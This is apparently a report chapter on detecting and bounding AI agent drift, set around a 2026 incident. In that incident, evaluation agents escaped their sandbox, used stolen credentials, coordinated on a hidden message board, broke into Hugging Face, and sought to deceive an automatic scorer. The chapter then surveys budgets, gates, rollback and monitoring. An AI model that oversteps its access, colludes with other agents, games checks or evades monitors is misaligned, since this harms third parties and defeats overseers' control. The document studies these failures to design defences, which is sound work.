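The best start date is probably 8 May, when an agent tried to break a restriction that OpenAI had deliberately set. The file written in April may have been harmless. Counting from 11 July would show how long OpenAI failed to notice the attack, but would leave out the previous two months, when its agents were already breaking rules.

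The date of recognition is also open to dispute, because responders already knew on 27 June that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. If that counts as recognition, the detection latency from 8 May falls to 50 days and the response time grows to 32 days. The exposure interval is 82 days either way.

If the limit is that no agent may enter another organisation's internal systems, the correction window ran from 8 May to 11 July, or 64 days. OpenAI began stopping the runs after 72 days, eight days too late. Under a stricter limit, that no agent may use somebody else's credentials, the window was five days, because on 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's access token, already exposed on the internet, to look for a missing file.

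### Why the early signals didn't lead to a lasting stop

An OpenAI team saw some of the behaviour about 18 days after the first attempt. The other 55 days of the 73-day delay came after that, so most of the delay was in working out what the behaviour meant. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about what it saw.

The alert of 27 June reached the right people, and they correctly linked it to ExploitGym. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack looked like ordinary work. To distinguish an intrusion from assigned work, somebody has to check whether the agent was supposed to attack each target, not just count the attacks.

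In early July, staff treated the outage as a security flaw in the software service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and reported the flaw to the vendor. The leaders of the incident response did not realise that a message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

OpenAI did pause a number of evaluations for about two days, but this did not prevent the intrusion. The clean-up erased the messages and closed one route to the internet, but it did not change the model's tendency to look for such routes. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later. Stopping the run on 27 June might have achieved just as little if OpenAI had later restarted the same model under similar conditions.

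OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The earlier alert came two weeks before the breach, so another one would have helped only if staff had interpreted it differently from the first.

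### How many agents took part and how fast they acted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had started on separate tasks, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. The messages therefore seem to have greatly affected what copies of the same model did.

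The 70,000 messages and files averaged about 580 an hour between the late evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, enough to occupy about ten reviewers each reading one a minute. Many of the messages were also in an abbreviated style that is hard to follow.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. This is an average of about 163 actions an hour over just under 108 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, or about 320 an hour.

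Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The count of 17,600 actions also covers two earlier days when agents were working from an outside server, so dividing it by 60 hours would give too high a rate, 293 an hour.

Even so, 163 actions an hour is a minimum, because Hugging Face could recover only what had left traces on its own systems and on the outside server. It could not see the work that agents did inside OpenAI. Spread over 700 agents, the recorded rate comes to one action per agent every four hours, compared with about 45 decisions an hour for each agent on Anthropic's internal platform.

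Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Hugging Face. But the few that succeeded took the agents from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The entire escalation could have happened between two daily reviews.

### What ended the intrusion

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents, a week before OpenAI knew that they were its own.

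The damage is therefore a poor measure of what the same agents could do in nine days without detection. If the coordinators had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much more active attack for another day and a half.

Hugging Face noticed sooner than OpenAI, although it had far less time to notice anything. About 58 hours passed between the agents' first access to internal data and their last recovered action. An automated system that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the intrusion. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

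OpenAI received the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. One of the agents completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

Stopping every copy took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the research model's family by 23 July, and it halted training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version that staff had missed.

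On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. Agents in AISI's hacking exercise had also reused what earlier agents left behind.

### What people could and couldn't undo

| What the agents did | What people could do afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Took credentials | Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them | Anything the agents had read while they worked |
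| Took control of servers | Hugging Face rebuilt them | The cost of the repair |
| Created accounts and message stores at OpenAI | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 message stores | The cost of finding them |
| Downloaded private code and data | Nobody could make every copy disappear with certainty | Possible copies elsewhere |
| Put stolen files in public places | The host could delete the files | Copies that other people had already made |

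In *Dead drops in public* (SC Media), a threat-intelligence firm reports that it had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored material. It listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files whose contents were largely intact. The agents had uploaded the material within about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. By the time OpenAI recognised its part in the incident, it could no longer know who else had a copy.

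Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that, according to the company, the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar test with many of the same tasks, so the two companies may be describing some of the same material. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

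### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

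The agents' motive affects what would prevent a repeat. If they were looking for solutions, protecting the solutions better would remove much of the incentive. It would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to hide how they got it.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it had taken part in the intrusion. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The conclusion about motive depends on the model's readings, but the evidence for the size of the attack is stronger. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their records include the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

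Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single autonomous agent, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Both could be right, since hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials could look like one attacker from outside. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July, while Hugging Face counts from 9 July, when agents were preparing the outside server.

### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

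OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Its filters against dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' output, but they would probably have flagged honest attempts at ExploitGym too, since the test requires agents to attack software.

Two other results are more informative. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software set-up from its coding product. Their tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often the second model would have stopped harmless work.

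Wijk and colleagues did not check any of this, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope, but they think the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. For now, OpenAI's claim depends on its own tests. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether this claim was among them.

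The product safeguards also weren't active during training, when the first warning signs appeared.

### How the case bears on drift

The intrusion is mainly a case of behaviour learned in training and noticed later. OpenAI had not approved the research model for release, so it had no approved behaviour to drift from. Its weights also stayed fixed during the evaluations in which the attack took place.

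But an agent can change during training much as it might drift if it kept learning after release. OpenAI found that agents sometimes got full marks for using forbidden shortcuts, which reinforced the habit. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one training run. In the refund example, customer ratings reinforce the agent's behavior in the same way as those marks.

Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, also rose sharply during training, while the overall rate stayed roughly constant. A monitor would have missed this change unless it weighted incidents by severity.

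The spread through messages is closer to drift in a group of deployed agents. Agents that found the board took on assignments from other agents, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly to help their peers. This shows how quickly shared messages can redirect agents already inclined to cheat, but not whether messages could do the same to agents without that inclination.

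The test conditions were also unusually likely to provoke such behaviour. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the board, though this would also happen if the chance of joining were the same at every step.

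An operator therefore can't use the share of agents that joined the attack to predict how often a deployed agent will misbehave. The delays may be a better guide to deployment, because real staff were handling real alerts. Much of the delay occurred because people mistook a change in the agents' behaviour for ordinary test activity or a software fault, and they could make the same mistake with a drifting agent.

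## Limiting what an agent can do between reviews

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before they stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An operator can prepare for such delays by limiting what an agent can do. A limit works even if nobody has noticed the agent's drift, but each kind of limit leaves some harm unbounded, and most slow down useful work.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how fast an agent acts. One common method is the *token bucket*:

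1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. It gains *r* tokens an hour but never holds more than *b*.
3. Every action uses up one token.
4. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait.

In *t* hours, the agent can take at most *b* + *r* × *t* actions. If it starts with *b* = 20 tokens and gains *r* = 10 an hour, it can take up to 30 actions in the first hour and 260 in the first day. It can still work in short bursts, but its long-run average can't exceed 10 actions an hour.

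A rate limit works well against an agent that runs out of control, such as a coding agent that keeps opening new tasks for itself. It does little about drift that doesn't make the agent act faster. The refund agent decides 400 requests a day before and after it drifts, so a limit high enough for its legitimate work also allows its wrong refunds. A limit on each agent would probably not have slowed the attack on Hugging Face much, since the recorded actions averaged one per agent every four hours. No rate limit helps when a single request can delete a database, as at PocketOS.

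### Sizing an action budget

An action budget caps the number or total weight of actions an agent may take before the next review. Unlike a token bucket, it doesn't refill with time. When the agent has used up its budget, it stops until someone has reviewed its work.

Suppose a company's agents pay suppliers, and each wrong payment costs the company $2,000 that it can't recover. If the company can tolerate a loss of $50,000 between reviews, it can tolerate 25 wrong payments. The program that counts payments can't distinguish wrong ones from correct ones, so the safe limit is 25 payments of any kind. Even if all of them were wrong, the company would lose no more than $50,000.

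If the company has 40 agents and gives each this budget, they can make 1,000 payments in total, and the company could lose $2 million. Dividing the 25 payments among the agents doesn't work, because each would get less than one. The agents have to share a single budget, and the program has to deduct each payment before the money leaves. Otherwise all 40 agents could check the budget at the same moment, see one payment left and each make it, which could cost the company $78,000 more than the budget allows.

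A budget this strict is hard to work within. If each agent makes one payment an hour, the 40 agents use up the budget in less than 40 minutes. One drifted agent could also use up the whole budget and stop the other 39. The company might assume that no more than a tenth of payments will ever be wrong and allow 250 payments, but the limit on its losses would then depend on the agents' behaviour, which drift changes. If half the payments are wrong, the company loses $250,000.

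A weighted budget lets harmless work continue. The company could set a budget of 50,000 points, one for each dollar it might lose, and deduct 2,000 points for a payment, 200 for deleting a customer record and 5 for a routine email. The deduction has to depend on how much the action affects, because one command can delete thousands of files, as happened to the developer who lost 48,000. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can do this. It runs a clean-up command on a temporary view of the files, counts the files it would delete, and blocks the deletion if the number is too high.

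Weights are estimates, and an operator who sets them from average losses will underestimate rare disasters. Budgets have another weakness, which is that a review that misses the drift renews the budget and allows further losses. If the company reviews its agents weekly and misses the drift for eight weeks, it could lose $50,000 each week, or $400,000 in total. A second, larger budget that only a more thorough review can renew would cap the total.

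### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit how much harm an agent can do between reviews. The operator lists the tools, records and recipients the agent needs, then gives it a credential that covers only those and has an expiry date. The refund agent, for instance, might be able to pay only the card the customer used, and only up to the purchase price. It could still refund a late return, but it couldn't send money to people who had bought nothing.

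A credential may allow more than its owner thinks, as Crane's did at PocketOS. Even when a credential allows only what its owner intended, an agent can drift into misusing it. The refund agent, for example, needs permission to pay refunds, and nearly all its harm comes from paying too many.

### Gates for irreversible actions

A reversibility gate lets reversible actions run and holds irreversible ones for approval or delay. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this purpose:

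| Class | Can people undo the action? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | The agent acts freely |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | The agent acts, then notifies |
| Compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | The agent asks, or uses a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks every time |
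| Irreversible | No | The agent never acts on its own |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent's side can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Before each action, a program looks up the tool, checks the details of the request and classifies the action. It treats any action that uses an unknown tool as irreversible.

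The gate fails if it puts an action in the wrong class. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, then compared their labels with the hints that developers attach to tools under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels and hints disagreed on the class of 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Under the hints, 20 tools would have run without the approval that the labels require, and 41 would have needed approval that the labels don't require. Neither the labels nor the hints are a reliable standard. When Sufi rated a sample of the tools with an AI model's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were stricter.

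Actions are hard to label as reversible or irreversible partly because the same command can be reversible in one setting and not in another. An agent sends the same command each time it closes a browser tab, but whether unsaved text can be recovered depends on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain fields but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a more elaborate editor.

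The gate also generates many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, and their gate would have generated 1,904 requests. At that rate, a company with 1,000 tasks a day would have to answer about 1,575 requests a day, which would take more than 26 hours at one a minute. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of the recorded runs, and only 119 of those would have finished without a request.

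People who face many approval requests are likely to approve them by habit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of well-bounded ones. The argument rests on older research into how people monitor reliable machines, not on tests with AI agents, but it fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code more often approve everything automatically. The paper recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that they regularly encounter planted errors, which lets an operator measure how many they catch.

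When an agent drifts, its requests change slowly, so a reviewer is more likely to approve them out of habit. Someone who approves refunds on 31-day-old receipts may see nothing odd about a refund on a 35-day-old receipt a week later.

### Holding actions before they take effect

A system can delay some otherwise irreversible actions to leave time to undo them. With *soft deletion*, the system hides a record when the agent deletes it and destroys the record only after a set period. With a *held payment*, the money leaves after a delay during which staff can cancel the payment.

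The hold protects only the most recent actions. If the retailer holds refunds for three days, it can cancel the last three days' payments when it stops the agent, which saves €6,000 of the €46,000 it would otherwise lose over 23 days. A hold long enough to save all of it would make honest customers wait more than three weeks for their money. Soft deletion has an advantage over a refund hold because people may notice missing records and complain, whereas few customers complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

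A hold also has to cover every route to the action, and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command-line tool run by a language model, proposes that every service report whether its client can undo an action, and until when. If one service calls others, it passes on the earliest deadline. The report comes with the response, too late for a check before the action, but an operator could use it to schedule a review before the deadline.

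Other systems hold actions until the agent has finished its whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task had failed, timed out or become invalid in some other way. Atomix released none of them, while a system that could only compensate afterwards released 400. Both delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as reversible, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid emails. The protection therefore depends on correct labels and applies only to actions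 that go through Atomix. Two other methods also released no invalid emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

These tests concern failed tasks, but a drifted refund agent completes its tasks without any technical fault, so Atomix would release its payments. The operator can add a check that runs before release, but it has to be able to detect a wrong refund.

### Rolling back an agent's work

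Several systems borrow the idea of a transaction from databases. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines it as a series of steps that becomes final only if the result meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise the system reverses the steps or compensates for them. *POLAR* (2026) describes two designs, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records the steps taken, and a separate agent undoes them, starting with the most recent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back the text an agent is working from, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world.

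In tests, rollback helped but was far from reliable. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents 30 customer-service tasks and made 30% of the tool calls fail. Agents using Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives. Restoring a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but in an email test with checkpoints, 200 of 500 invalid emails were still sent.

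*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a fault in which an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent can't tell whether to try again. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could complete, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated an action in 53% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice. Commercial models also did much worse at recovery than at the tasks themselves.

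The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Three of the twelve tasks used services that supported such keys, and on those the agents always recovered and never repeated an action. Across all twelve, keys raised recovery from 43% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problem affects clean-up after drift. If the retailer takes back 920 refunds and some confirmations get lost, it could charge some customers twice.

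Rollback can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then restored the original version. This erased the other person's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. Such conflicts may be rare within a single task, but after three weeks of drift, much legitimate work may depend on the agent's changes.

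Agents may be less careful when their actions can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one condition, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. If a company makes 80% of an agent's harm recoverable but the agent then acts twice as often, lasting harm falls by 60% instead of 80%.

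### Harm made up of permitted steps

A limit on individual actions doesn't prevent harm that adds up over many of them. If payments above $500 need approval, an agent can still pay one supplier $9,800 in twenty payments of $490. It may do this without meaning to evade the rule, because it has learned from its notes that small payments go through faster. A limit on the daily total for each recipient would stop this, unless the agent spreads the payments over several recipients.

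Steps that look harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary in a chat channel, which may publish the key. Cordon records the sources of each result the agent derives, holds outgoing messages and checks the whole chain before releasing them.

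Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. Defences adapted from existing approaches, such as filters on outgoing text and checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 in time, detected another five only after the harm, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both the workflows and the adapted defences, so Cordon would probably do less well elsewhere. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks in these tests took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, perhaps partly because it ended the blocked ones early.

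Waghmare and Sufi tried a simpler rule. Once an agent has read any data, their gate treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They tested it on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The gate asked for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a gate that only distinguished reading from writing, and it made nine more requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, rather than as ordinary reading.

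Both systems check for combinations within one task or session. When an agent drifts, the harmful pattern can extend over hundreds of tasks, each of which would pass these checks on its own.

### Releasing to a few copies first

An operator can install a new version on a few copies and watch them before extending it to the rest. In the chain of 1,000 shops, a faulty update exhausts the €50,000 limit in 36 minutes if it reaches every copy, but takes two and a half days if it reaches only ten. OpenAI, by contrast, had finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update two days before it recognised the problem.

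This works for faults that arrive with an update, but drift starts later, so the trial may end before any drift appears. The chain could instead start one copy well ahead of the others and keep it ahead. If drift depends on experience, the lead copy should drift first. The lead has to be at least as long as the exposure interval, which is 23 days in the refund example. In that time, one lead copy would cost the chain €46,000, just inside the limit, while ten would cost it €460,000.

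The lead copy gives no warning if all the copies share notes, or if something makes them all drift at once, such as a change in how customers behave. It may also never drift because its customers are unusually honest.

### Deciding how much autonomy an action gets

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a rule for choosing among these limits. It judges each kind of action by five criteria: how serious an error would be, how easily people can reverse it, whether the decision can wait for a person, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. The result is the highest level of autonomy that the action may have:

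| Highest level | What happens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent acts, and people may learn of it later | Undo is automatic and fast, errors do little harm, a good independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| Bounded autonomy | The agent acts within preset limits, and people can veto actions and audit a sample | The action is easy to reverse or check and can't wait for a person, or it misses only one condition for full autonomy |
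| Approved autonomy | A person approves each action | An error would be serious or hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review |
| Advice only | The agent proposes, and a person decides and acts | No good check exists, and errors would be serious or attackers could influence the action |

An agent can take some actions on its own within set limits, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for a limited time. Merging AI-written code that controls logins requires approval. Some decisions always stay with people, including changing the agent's limits and retraining a model.

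A mistaken refund on a valid receipt does little harm, and a program can check the refund against the shop's own sales records, which customers can't easily alter. Reversibility is the only test it fails, so the rule seems to allow bounded autonomy. But the paper also limits bounded autonomy to reversible actions, which would exclude refunds, so an operator would have to decide which part to follow. Without a receipt, there is no good check and customers can lie, so the agent may only advise.

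The rule is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it reduces harm. Its main weakness against drift is that it judges actions one at a time. One €50 error is minor, but 920 of them cost €46,000, so the operator still needs a budget. The rule also requires a human decision before retraining, but an agent can drift through its notes without being retrained.

Partnership on AI comes closer to covering this. Its criteria for real-time monitoring are the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its design enables it to do. Persistent memory and the freedom to choose and combine tools are among the affordances that call for more monitoring. A refund agent that keeps notes would therefore get more monitoring than one that has the same powers but keeps none.

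### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading offers a precedent, because trading firms have long used software that acts faster than people can review. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have automatic limits on such software. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its limits didn't work. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

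Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July, it installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked his work. That server still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting that had once activated this old code now marked orders for the new programme. When such orders arrived on 1 August, the server kept sending them to the market because the function that should have stopped it when an order was complete no longer worked.

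In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss was about $10 million per minute.

From about 8:01 that morning until trading opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders or shown on the monitoring screen. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted trades would have passed $2 million in under a second.

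Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, so staff searched for the cause while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the losses worse.

Knight had a staged release, a loss limit, a monitor and a way to roll back, and none of them helped. The staged release couldn't have revealed the fault, because orders for the new programme began only on 1 August. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case involved a single error and software that did not change, so it shows how fast losses can grow but not how drift begins.

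### What trading rules require

The market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block certain orders before they reach the market. One set of controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, which works like a shared action budget. Another must stop duplicate orders and orders with an unreasonable price or size. It must check orders over a short period as well as individually, which makes it harder for a large error to pass as many small orders. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. In its order on Knight, the SEC didn't list a separate kill switch among the rule's requirements, but it faulted the firm for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

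The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system has to switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms also need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

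An operator of AI agents could copy much of this, but harm is easier to limit in trading. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add up its exposure in dollars before it sends the next one. A deleted record, a misleading email and a leaked medical history have no common unit. Orders also reach the market through a few connections that the broker controls, whereas an agent may use dozens of tools and find credentials that nobody knew it could reach. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways around their controls, which Knight's software did not do.

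Mistaken trades are also easier to offset than some of the mistakes an agent can make. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by accident, although at a huge loss. An operator has no comparable way to offset the harm when an agent publishes a secret.

For drift, the most important difference between the two cases is how abnormal the behaviour looks. An automatic threshold would have stopped Knight almost at once, because its positions were far larger than any it intended to hold. A limit of 400 decisions a day would not stop the refund agent from issuing 40 wrong refunds a day, because those refunds are among the decisions it is allowed to make.

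## When correction after detection is no longer enough

Budgets, gates and holds give people more time to notice drift and correct it. That time is enough if the shortest exposure interval an operator can achieve is no longer than the correction window.

Some exposure intervals are now short. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to decide, the exposure interval is about 29 minutes. That is shorter than the 2.4-hour correction window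 in the earlier example of an agent taking 10,000 actions an hour, but longer than the 14-minute window at 100,000 actions an hour.

A monitor can detect a breach like this from a single event, but gradual drift takes longer. Even a well-tuned statistical test needs about a month of decisions to detect a small rise in the refund agent's errors, and staff can't shorten that by working faster.

Whether correction after detection is enough also depends on which limit the agents must not cross. When OpenAI replayed the activity from the July intrusion through its expanded monitoring, the alert came more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but about half an hour after they had escaped their test environment.

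When agents get faster or their drift gets harder to see, an operator can often still correct them in time by improving the monitoring or slowing them down. This doesn't work when a single action can cause more harm than the limit allows, because that leaves no time for correction.

### Christiano's low-stakes condition

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar condition in *low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, developers keep retraining it, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

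The formal version uses three quantities. The largest difference that any one decision can make to the final outcome is *ρ*, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the latest data. *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do almost as well as a fully aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most the order of:

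> *ρ* × *k* × √*T*

The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before retraining. Because the total shortfall grows with the square root of *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks the longer the system is in use.

Suppose one decision by the refund agent can cost at most €50. The agent made 9,200 decisions in the 23 days before staff stopped it, so *ρk* is €460,000. The retailer lost a tenth of that, because only a tenth of the decisions were wrong.

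A long delay weakens the guarantee. If the unstated constant in the formula is 1, *T* must exceed *k*² before the limit falls below the loss from getting every decision wrong. With a 23-day delay, that takes about 85 million decisions, or 580 years at 400 a day, compared with 160,000 decisions, or 400 days, with a one-day delay. These figures describe the worst case, so they don't predict the retailer's losses, but they show how much the guarantee depends on quick retraining.

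The argument also depends on a good training objective. If the retailer retrained the agent on customer ratings, each round would make it more generous. The mathematical guarantee holds for simple, convex problems, which don't include training neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

When the condition fails because *ρ* is large, good average behaviour is no longer enough to protect people. The PocketOS agent could have made thousands of sound decisions before it deleted the database, and retraining it afterwards would not have restored the data. Developers then have to make sure the agent will handle rare, dangerous decisions correctly before it faces them, or prevent it from making them.

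Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world where any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on his post, gives a related case in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. One possible remedy in the notes is to count meeting any precondition as a harm. For an agent, creating an unneeded administrator account could count as a harm even if nobody ever uses it. The remedy only works for preconditions that someone has thought of.

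OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly reserves its main safeguards for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". For these risks, the company requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

### A decision with a permanent loss

Suppose a company gains $200,000 a month from an agent that has a 1% chance of drifting in any month. If the agent drifts, the company loses $2 million before staff stop it, but can recover. The expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a month, so the company still gains $180,000 a month on average, and correction after detection is enough.

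Now suppose that if the agent drifts, there is also a 1-in-50 chance of a permanent $2 billion loss. This adds an expected cost of 1% × 2% × $2 billion, or $400,000 a month, and turns the gain into an expected loss of $220,000 a month.

Whether faster detection would help depends on when the permanent loss happens. The $2 million loss in the table is proportional to the exposure interval.

| When the permanent loss can happen | Exposure interval | Expected result per month |
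|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 days | +$180,000 |
| With the first harmful action | 20 days | −$220,000 |
| With the first harmful action | 5 days | −$205,000 |
| Equally likely on any day before staff stop the agent | 20 days | −$220,000 |
| Equally likely on any day before staff stop the agent | 5 days | +$95,000 |

If the first harmful action causes the loss, even instant detection saves only the $20,000. The company has to make drift less likely, make the loss smaller or keep the agent from taking that action. To break even only by making drift less likely, it would have to reduce the chance from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 111.

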